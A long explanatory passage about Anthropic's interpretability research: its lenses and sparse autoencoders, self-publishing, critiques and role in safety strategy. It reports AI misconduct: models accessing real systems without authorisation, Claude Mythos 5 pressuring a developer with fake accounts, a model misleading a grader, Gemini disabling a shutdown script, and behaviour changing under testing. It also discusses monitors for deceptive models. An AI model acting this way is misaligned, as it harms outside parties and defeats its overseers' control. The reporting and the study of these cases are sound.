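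The replication also produced a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary contains single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. A token meaning "what does this mean" appeared when a sentence was ambiguous. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun, but when the researchers steered it away from such tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The examples are few and hand-picked, but they suggest that models also represent what they are about to work out.

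In the October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every position in the training texts equal weight, though some positions add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also uses a different way of tracing effects back through the model, taken from another method called the R-lens, and filters out meaningless tokens.

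The J++ lens was more reliable than either earlier lens at finding intermediate concepts, though the team considers this result preliminary. It is still a single matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the original. It also reads activations as separate tokens, as the original did, so a concept such as prompt injection shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to recognise that they belong together.

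## Publishing research outside peer review

When a researcher submits a paper to a journal, an editor sends it to other specialists, whose reports help the editor decide whether to publish it. The interpretability team skips this step for most of its work and publishes on its own website, where no outside editor can reject a paper.

### Papers, essays and lab-meeting notes

The team's long papers often have interactive figures. The site also carries short essays and preliminary notes on single topics. Since 2023 the team has collected its smallest pieces, which it will probably never write up as papers, in the "Circuits Updates". In the first issue, *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Anthropic used the same wording in October 2026.

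An update can contain almost anything. In Anthropic's April 2024 issue, Tom Henighan wrote about caloric theory, the once-accepted idea that heat is a fluid. Sadi Carnot used this false theory to work out the principle behind heat engines, and Henighan argued that superposition could be similarly useful even if it turns out to be false.

The table counts the items in Anthropic's feed up to 6 July 2026, plus three later ones. Classifying an item as a paper or a shorter piece is partly a matter of judgement.

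| Year | Papers | Circuits Updates | Notes, essays, tools and links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2025 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 2026, to early December | at least 5 | at least 3 | at least 1 |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* was the only full paper of 2024. Readers who wanted to follow the team's methods that year had to rely mostly on notes the team called preliminary.

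### The debt to Distill

The team took its format from Distill. On the Transformer Circuits home page, Anthropic also credits the example of David Ha, a researcher who built standalone websites for projects such as *World Models*.

Distill's volunteer editors announced a one-year pause in July 2021 and said they might extend it indefinitely. Olah and Cammarata were two of the four people who drafted the announcement, about five months before the Thread opened. Distill (2021) gave burnout as one reason and attributed it partly to the editors' conflicting roles. Editors sometimes spent more than 50 hours helping with an article that they or a colleague then had to accept or reject. Authors sometimes offered them co-authorship in return, but accepting would have created a conflict of interest. Editors also wrote many of the articles themselves. Some critics saw this as a kind of corruption,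 and the journal avoided publishing several editors' articles as a result.

The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's original purpose, which was to help interactive articles count as real scientific publications. After four years, they thought that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative ones hadn't changed their minds.

They still saw benefits in peer review, which can filter out weak papers, give junior researchers feedback, and push groups at different institutions to answer each other's criticism. But they doubted that these benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and they weren't sure how well it catches errors. They thought reviewers would put in far more effort if journals concentrated on controversial and important papers. They expected authors to publish most other work themselves after asking colleagues for comments.

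The Thread departs from one part of this model, its neutrality between institutions. Distill's editors recommended one-off websites as neutral ground because co-authors from other institutions may feel less comfortable when a paper appears on one organisation's blog. The Thread's home page mentions possible collaborations with other institutions, but the site's feed describes it as "Anthropic's Interpretability Research".

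### What replaces the referees

The team shows drafts to other researchers and publishes some of their comments with the paper. Other comments arrive long after publication, when few people are likely to see them, so Anthropic's January 2024 update included a digest of recent ones.

Outside replications can also improve on a paper. The largest dictionaries in *Towards Monosemanticity* consisted mostly of features that fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Nanda repeated the work and found that the encoder weights of these features all pointed in nearly the same direction, even in separate training runs. He couldn't explain the direction, but Anthropic published a likely explanation in February 2024. These features put almost all their weight on a few neurons that are weakly active on all text. Those neurons gave the encoder a nearly constant input, which training could use to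 lower a feature's activity. The sparsity penalty therefore seemed to have suppressed these features before they came to represent anything useful.

Anthropic's own researchers do some of the checking, which is useful but not independent. In *Circuit Tracing*, the team noticed that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, and suggested that these were interference weights, the useless connections that superposition creates. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) acknowledged that the team had offered no further evidence for this, and trained a one-layer transformer in which they could study such weights directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies of Claude Opus 4.6 with other interpretability methods before publishing them.

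The global workspace paper of July 2026 came with the most elaborate substitute for peer review so far. Anthropic invited commentaries from the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, four researchers who study AI consciousness, and Nanda. Dehaene and Naccache say they had several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey in May and June. The paper changed during that time, partly in response to their queries, and they marked the passages in their commentary that discuss the later findings.

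In some ways this is better than ordinary review. The reviewers are named, readers can see the criticism, and the authors ran new experiments in response to it. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and none of them could stop publication. Dehaene and Naccache had reason to welcome a paper that extends their theory, and Nanda was a core researcher on the team's first paper. The commentaries may still be sound despite these ties, and Nanda reports several failed replications in his.

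The team has also posted *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and *Toy Models of Superposition* on arXiv, where researchers share papers without peer review. Three Anthropic researchers helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. That article is about the field as a whole, and the team did not publish it on the Thread.

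### How the team corrected "ghost grads"

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton recommended a method called ghost grads for training sparse autoencoders, but the team had stopped using it within three months.

The method was meant to revive dead features, which take up computation but never fire. A dead feature can't recover by ordinary training. ReLU sets its output to zero, and a small change to its weights leaves the output at zero, so training has no direction in which to improve it. The team's earlier remedy, resampling, restarted such features with new weights. Ghost grads instead added a second calculation at each training step. Let r be the error that the live features leave, and let g be what the dead features would output if an exponential function replaced their ReLU:

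*r = x − x̂*

*g = Σᵢ exp(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) dᵢ, summed over dead features only*

*ghost loss = |r − s·g|², with s chosen so that s·g is half as long as r*

The exponential is always positive and rising, so training can now adjust the dead features, which are those that had not fired for 2 million tokens. The extra loss pushes them to account for what the live features leave out. The method scales this loss to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction error and adds it to the total.

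Jermyn and Templeton reported that with ghost grads very few features stayed dead, often none, and that the autoencoders did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation needed, but Jermyn and Templeton thought this was often worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large dictionary could die even with resampling. For example, if half of a 100,000-feature dictionary dies, training 50,000 features with ghost grads takes about as much computation and leaves as many alive.

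A month later, Tom Conerly reported a bug. The team's code had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost grads for a while. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly also narrowed the original claim, reporting that ghost grads were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones, and that the team did not understand when or why the method worked.

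In March, Anthropic reported that other changes to its training, including bug fixes, had made several earlier techniques unnecessary. The April update described the new training method, under which fewer than 1% of features died and the team saw no improvement in loss from ghost grads or resampling. The original result may well have been right for the set-up in which the team obtained it, but it didn't hold once the rest of the training changed. Dead features remained a problem, however, as most features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, published that May, were dead.

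The team left the old notes online and put a notice above each one, "Our views on ghost grads have changed," with a pointer to the March update. Anyone who returns to the January page will see the notice before the method, but it doesn't reach people who have already copied the method into their own code. Outside developers had added ghost grads to at least one public library.

A referee would probably not have found the bug, because it was in code the note did not describe. But the referee might well have asked for results on larger models before the team recommended the method.

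In similar notices on the Thread, the team reported that it had changed its mind about two more training techniques from the February update, and that an earlier version of the January 2025 issue contained a mistake.

### The case for the format

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The team recommended ghost grads on 23 January and published a replacement for it on 26 April. Outsiders can respond quickly too. GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong forum posts, lists an open-source replication of the team's crosscoder note dated two days after the note. Neuronpedia announced a public version of the Jacobian lens in *The Residual Stream* four days after the global workspace paper.

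The team also uses the updates to report failures. In January 2024 it described its attempts to find features in networks with 16 to 64 neurons per layer that recognise handwritten digits. It had expected this to be easier than studying language models. Many features looked like different ways of drawing a digit, but the team found no clear evidence that they were more than clusters of similar images. To reconstruct the activations well, it had to use almost as many features as there were images, or let many features fire at once. It eventually moved on to language models.

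Another failed experiment became an argument for the format. To reduce shrinkage, the team replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one based on the tanh function. The new autoencoders scored better on the standard measures of sparsity and reconstruction, often by a wide margin, but researchers found their features much harder to interpret. Many features fired far too often, some on more than 10% of inputs. The team dropped the idea, though it used a tanh penalty again in the cross-layer transcoder of 2025.

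Olah and Jermyn used this episode in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024) to argue that numbers can mislead in a young field. Researchers may carefully measure something that doesn't track the property they care about. Mature sciences can rely on summary statistics because they have a short list of hypotheses to test. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing explanations of the Sun's energy would have missed the right one, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics.

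Olah and Jermyn want researchers to look at a lot of raw data, which usually requires custom interactive displays. They compare these to the glassware that early chemists made for themselves. A journal that prints static pages can't easily include interactive displays.

Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative evidence. Their main safeguard is to look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex and detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument. The cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope had this kind of structure, so it didn't matter how many uninteresting specimens he had looked at before. Olah and Jermyn consider the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors another example.

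### Objections and partial remedies

This is a good defence of chosen examples when the claim is that something exists, but not when the claim is about how common it is. In the January 2024 update, the team listed features from an eight-layer model and said plainly that it had looked for ones relevant to safety, so they were not a random sample. Readers could still easily get the impression that such features are typical.

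Olah and Jermyn's test also raises doubts about some of the team's later work. They warn that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, can look structured mainly because the image itself is structured. Attribution graphs have a similar weakness, since their structure may come partly from the transcoder that stands in for the model. Anthropic acknowledged in its public summary of the circuit-tracing research that some of the mechanisms may be artifacts. To address this, the team intervenes on the original model and reports how often the method works, but the team still chooses which cases to show.

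Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat an experiment on its activations. The team has done quite a lot to help others test its methods, though. It has released its circuit-tracing library, code for training natural language autoencoders, trained autoencoders for open models, and code for the J++ lens. Goodfire and others have used open models to test the methods. But a test on Qwen can't settle a claim about Claude, so Nanda's failed replications were inconclusive. Dehaene and Naccache could propose experiments on Claude, but Anthropic had to run them.

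Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what the team finds, because it sells the models that the team helps assess for safety before release. The team does publish uncomfortable results, such as the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. That is some evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't tell which results went unpublished, and the invited commentaries don't address this.

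Distill faced a milder version of the problem. Distill (2018) noted that social ties in a small field created many potential conflicts of interest, and that it often had to bring in independent acting editors. The Thread could also bring in independent editors for its most important papers. Anthropic's May 2026 update names an editor, Harish Kamath, but Kamath is one of the team's regular authors.

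The team asks readers not to give its informal notes much weight, yet for much of 2024 they were the main record of its methods, and other people built on them. Warning notices and follow-up studies like the one by Turner and colleagues help, but a reader who finds a note through a citation may still not know that the team has since changed its approach.

Publishing in a journal would not have solved this. *Zoom In* appeared in the journal Distill, and Cammarata challenged its evidence for superposition six years later, in a self-published essay labelled a working hypothesis. An outside researcher was checking Goodfire's follow-up work within weeks.

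## The team's influence on other researchers

Other researchers have taken up much of what the team publishes on the Thread, although most of it has not been through a journal's peer review. Some of this influence can be traced through shared terms, changes of employer and the dates of papers. Much of the rest can only be guessed at, because people who work on the same problem often don't write down where they got an idea.

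### The field's name and its central problem

As Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. The term first appeared in the Distill articles, before Anthropic was founded. The team gave it its first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into source code. The organisers of a 2024 workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, defined it in similar words.

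The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, bases much of its discussion of methods on the team's account of why networks are hard to read. Two of the 29 authors, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, were at Anthropic, and a third, Jeff Wu, joined the company after finishing the work. Like the team, the review rejects single neurons and attention heads as units of study. It uses superposition to rule out older techniques such as principal component analysis, which can't find more directions than a layer has dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, can find more, and the review calls it the most popular of its kind.

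The review also lists eight limitations of these methods, and some of the objections come from the Thread. Sharkey and colleagues cite the team's notes on features spread over several attention heads or layers, and Henighan's note on caloric theory when they ask whether superposition is true or merely useful. But they call the entries in a dictionary "latents" rather than "features", because researchers use "feature" for several different ideas, and they conclude that the field needs clearer concepts than superposition.

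The review is good evidence that many researchers shared the team's view of the problem, but weaker evidence that they got it from the team. Its lead author, Lee Sharkey, had worked on sparse autoencoders before the team published anything about them. The review also separately covers methods that start from a human concept and look for it in the model, many of which grew out of earlier research on language processing.

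The team's newer methods have quickly entered reference works. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that Barez, Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, covers crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders and the Jacobian lens, which was then four months old. It also uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

### People who carried the ideas

Neel Nanda was one of the four core researchers on the team's first paper and now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. GreaterWrong lists about 40 forum posts under the tag "Transformer Circuits", and 11 of them are by Nanda. His posts include a November 2022 video walkthrough of the induction-heads paper and a series of 200 open problems that began a month later, with one instalment on polysemanticity and superposition. Nanda also created TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining and editing a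 language model's activations.

Nanda mentors at MATS, a training programme that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. The team's ideas very plausibly reached newcomers this way, but it is hard to say how many people they reached.

Researchers have also brought ideas to Anthropic. Hoagy Cunningham led a study of SAEs outside Anthropic eight months before co-writing *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Jeff Wu and Jan Leike helped write OpenAI's SAE paper and have since worked at Anthropic, where Leike co-wrote the 2025 paper on auditing a model with a hidden objective. The author lists that document these moves don't give the reasons for them.

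The Anthropic Fellows Program also connects the team to other researchers. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, the Fellows who built the circuit-tracing library, later wrote the joint report on the method with Lindsey, Nanda and others.

### Who followed whom on sparse autoencoders

The team's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, posed the problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve. Later that year Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted the first attempt to solve it with sparse autoencoders, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They gave Anthropic's results as their motivation.

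Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made artificial activations from twice as many features as there were dimensions, then trained an SAE to reconstruct them. To their slight surprise, the SAE recovered the original features. It did so over a fairly wide range of sparsity penalties, and with dictionaries up to about eight times larger than necessary. Results on a small language model looked quite different, and they could not tell whether they had found its real features. They presented further work from early 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*.

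Trenton Bricken, later the first author of the Anthropic team's SAE paper, commented on the Conjecture report. According to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication by other researchers, Bricken also repeated the experiment at Anthropic. So the team and outside researchers had some contact well before either group published language model results that it considered convincing.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a study of two small open models. They credited Anthropic for the idea of superposition and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge for the method. They had a language model explain each feature and predict where it would fire. The features were easier to explain than neurons or the directions that older methods find, but this advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

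They also tested the features on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They had to change fewer SAE features than principal components to make the model answer as if the sentence had named someone else.

The Anthropic team published its own paper on 4 October, after the outside researchers had published their method. Bricken and colleagues described the outside work as independent but a response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and called their own method similar to that of Sharkey and his co-authors. This account seems fair, apart from the early contact through Bricken.

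The Anthropic paper nevertheless seems to have been the one that drew in the larger laboratories. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's work "often becomes an MI [mechanistic interpretability] focus" and list 11 papers that followed the paper within about a year. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, trained SAEs for every layer of Llama 3 8B. Google DeepMind published two new SAE designs and then *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

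At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Their design, taken from a 2013 paper, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the sparsity directly instead of penalising active features. Few features stopped activating altogether, even in the largest dictionary. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation, as Sharkey and colleagues point out in their review. Gabriel Goh, who worked on the OpenAI paper, had written *Zoom In* with Olah in 2020, so the two laboratories' interest in features also has a common origin.

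By 2025 the team was using other researchers' improvements. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda had published a paper on transcoders in June 2024, nine months before the team published its cross-layer version. That version also used the JumpReLU function, which DeepMind had already used in one of its SAE designs.

### The dispute over earlier research

Saphra and Wiegreffe's main complaint is that researchers who moved from images to language did not engage with a community already doing similar work. Specialists in language processing had studied the linguistic structure inside neural networks since at least 2016, and held their first workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. They had trained probes to read grammar from activations, linked single neurons to sentiment, and removed attention heads to see what changed. Although the study of circuits was new in image research, Saphra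 and Wiegreffe argue that in language research it continued earlier work.

They point out that Nanda's 2022 guide to the field attributed activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another prompt, to a paper from that year, although two papers had used it in 2020. They also note that popular guides, including some of Nanda's, often start their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, when the team's first papers came out, so a newcomer who relied on them would miss the earlier work.

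The same dispute arose over SAEs. In a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a forum post about the Cunningham paper, a reader noted that most citations in its introduction were to AI safety groups. One of the researchers replied that a search for similar methods had found little beyond a 2021 paper by Yun and others. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven language-processing papers on sparse encodings, the earliest from 2018.

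Publishing habits made the problem worse. Until mid-2023, newcomers shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people concerned about AI risk argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up AI development. Many language specialists didn't know this community existed.

The charge is convincing about the community's reading lists, but less so about the team's main results. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say the induction-heads work went beyond earlier studies, which described attention heads one at a time, by explaining how pairs of heads interact. They also credit the newcomers with making the subject popular. Language specialists increasingly use the newcomers' label for their own research, partly because it attracts students and grants. Saphra also co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which starts its history in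 1969 and counts much of the older research as part of the field.

### The case against the whole approach

In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire organised a meeting on the next five years of interpretability. Potts (2025) wrote in a paper for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Three months earlier, the magazine AI Frontiers had published a particularly blunt example, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025).

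They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation about a paragraph long. If such a short explanation were complete, a far simpler model could presumably do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

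Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe several methods that disappointed. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of research "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns across many neurons without first working out the circuits.

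The argument about length is a good reason to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model. It applies much less to partial explanations, which can be useful without covering every case. For instance, Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data without fully explaining the model. The list of failures is also rather broad, since it includes saliency maps, the method Olah wanted to distinguish circuits from.

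The complaints quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe include one that a paper on representation engineering, co-written by Hendrycks, ignored about five years of earlier research.

### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, looks for a measurable task on today's models that tracks it, and tries the simplest methods first.

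In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they never had to look at its activations.

The announcement opens with an Anthropic experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the steering had worked by subtracting the difference between a single pair of prompts, and that ambitious interpretability had been useless for this. His account oversimplifies the experiment, since most of the directions Anthropic tested were SAE features. Still, the DeepMind team points out that SAEs did no better than simple steering, although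 it would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged its progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations, and felt that it learned little about their value in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It learned much more from later tests on practical tasks, and concluded that SAEs were not useful enough to justify "the field's levels of investment".

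Part of the Anthropic team was ahead of DeepMind in practice. Lindsey's group of five had already used steering in a real audit. The DeepMind team thanks Lindsey, Sam Marks and several people outside both companies for making some of its points earlier, so the idea was not Anthropic's alone. But DeepMind had cut back its SAE research in March 2025, months before that audit, and was the first of the two to announce a change of strategy for its whole team. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic only in December 2026.

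The two groups also work differently. Lindsey's group follows its curiosity about a strange behaviour and uses measurable tasks mostly as a final check. DeepMind advises most researchers to set a time limit, often two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real. One commenter on the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries around practical benefits. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

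### Whether one company set the agenda

Hendrycks and Hiscott complain that attention to this research depends mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In a comment under DeepMind's announcement, someone who appears to be Hendrycks blames a "genius worship culture" around Olah.

The worry seems justified for SAEs in 2024. The Anthropic team guessed that it then employed about a third of the field, and just one of its papers led many other groups to take up the method, including a DeepMind team with the resources to work on almost anything. Admiration for Anthropic explains only part of this. SAEs also gave researchers clear metrics to improve, which attracts work to a method no matter who proposes it. Outside funding mattered too, as charities linked to the effective altruism movement had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

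Other lines of research continued meanwhile. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on explaining models' mechanisms. It lists projects such as splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations, and studying how structure forms during training. In 2026 Goodfire made the most prominent case for returning to single neurons.

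The concentration probably did more harm by delaying criticism. DeepMind's report that simple probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests came about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and a former member of Anthropic's team led the group that produced it. Language specialists had argued since 2019 that claims about probes needed proper baselines. If the two communities had been reading each other's work, someone might have made the comparison much sooner.

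## The team's place in Anthropic's safety strategy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has explained several times what it expects interpretability to do for safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it wrote that a model that passes even very hard safety tests might be safe or might only be pretending to be. Anthropic thought other methods had almost no chance of telling these cases apart, and that interpretability could perhaps do so, though with great difficulty. It therefore wanted interpretability research to detect deception and to check whether its other alignment methods had worked.

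In May 2023, the team's essay *Interpretability Dreams* described the more ambitious aim of understanding a model completely enough to rule out hidden problems. A single feature for concealment, active at the wrong moment, can reveal a problem, but ruling problems out is much harder because researchers would need a full list of the model's features and a correct account of what each one does.

The team knew it had no such list. In its January 2024 update, Anthropic reported that it kept finding interpretable features but had no clear evidence that it had "found all of them". The open problems it suggested to other researchers in the same issue were about attention heads and toy models, and none was about misbehaviour by a model that people were using.

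### A target for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei argued that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody can see how models work. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people, and he compared questioning the model about this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Nobody had yet caught a model "red-handed" in a real situation, so people argued about the danger from theory. Better interpretability might also let companies block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one by one. Models could also be used for decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, such as mortgage decisions, and Amodei said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from such uses.

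Amodei's long-term goal was something like a brain scan for models. Developers would scan a model, correct any problem with further training, and scan it again. The second scan is informative only if that training didn't teach the model to look healthy on scans.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he called for more researchers, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He argued that if democracies had a lead over China, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

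Amodei said Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model might have a billion concepts or more, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3% of them. But only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary ever fired in the team's sample, so the share is nearer 1%.

The 2027 target is also hard to check, because the essay doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems". Anthropic has written more testable goals elsewhere. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one set in February 2026, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme. The goal had a deadline of 1 January 2027, a stated confidence level ("moderate") and a planned comparison to decide whether Anthropic had met it. Anthropic declared it complete in October 2026. An equivalent test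 for interpretability might specify a set of models with hidden faults and the share that auditors have to find.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that models need as they become more capable. When the company announced the first version in September 2023, it had not yet written the requirements for AI Safety Level 4, a category for models well beyond those of the time. It said these requirements might depend on unsolved research, such as using interpretability to "demonstrate mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically in certain ways. In 2025 Amodei called it "likely" that interpretability scans would be a key part of how the company tests and deploys models at that level. Neither statement commits Anthropic to withholding a model that it can't scan.

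The policy became looser in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces several criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, including that the third version drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In principle, a strict rule like this could have made interpretability a condition of release, because a company that can't see inside a model may be unable to give that assurance. The new version gives Anthropic more freedom to proceed without it.

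Anthropic can still choose to wait, and on 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay announcing a delay, which news outlets described differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026) reported a delay in training to give the company time to strengthen security and improve alignment.

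Anthropic has used interpretability more than these policies required. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, it has examined models' internals before release, and it publishes results in its system cards. This is a better sign of the team's importance to the company than anything in the 2023 policy, but Anthropic could stop without breaking a promise.

### Whether interpretability can find a deceptive model

Neel Nanda argued against relying on such scans in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which *Reverse engineering* lists among the critiques of the field. He doubted that interpretability, or any other current approach, would give very high confidence that a powerful model isn't deceptive.

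The team's own results support this objection, since its dictionaries are incomplete and a feature's label can be misleading. If a scan finds no problems, the model may be honest or the tools may have missed something. The objection is strong against the 2023 aim of ruling out hidden problems. It is weaker against the 2027 target of finding only most problems, but a tool could meet that target and still miss deception, since a deceptive model may be the hardest kind to catch.

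Nanda still thought interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, each of which can catch what the others miss. A layer adds less if it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor of a model's written reasoning catches 80% of dangerous actions and a monitor of its activations catches 50%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the activation monitor catches only actions that the other would have caught anyway, they still miss 20%.

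An unreliable tool can be worth having if it works when the model writes nothing suspicious. There is some evidence that the team's tools do. In Claude Mythos Preview, for example, they found signs that the model was trying to mislead a grader, which it didn't mention in its written output. But some of a model's habits might not involve the representations that these tools read.

### Investigating real incidents

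On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. It later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet.

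The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

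These cases depend on what the model believed about its situation. In the misconfigured evaluations, Claude might have believed its instructions and treated the real computers as part of the simulation, or it might have noticed that they were real and found reasons to carry on. A transcript may not show which happened if the model never wrote down its doubts.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. According to Calvin's list, the company told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from this claim. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the July and AISI incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning,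 and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A misconfiguration could not explain the AISI case, because AISI had intended the model to have internet access.

The company had described both faults in earlier system cards. In these incidents at least, it had detected the tendencies but had not removed them or prevented them from causing harm. A tool that met the 2027 target would likewise detect problems without removing them or preventing harm.

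Anthropic also found the incidents without using interpretability. It first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts involving internet access, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

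Such a search would be hard with the team's more compute-intensive tools. At 50 activations per transcript, the rate the team used to measure evaluation awareness, a natural language autoencoder would have to generate about 12 trillion tokens to cover all 481 million transcripts, but only 225,000 to cover the nine from AISI. For now, these tools make more sense for examining a few incidents already found by methods that use less compute.

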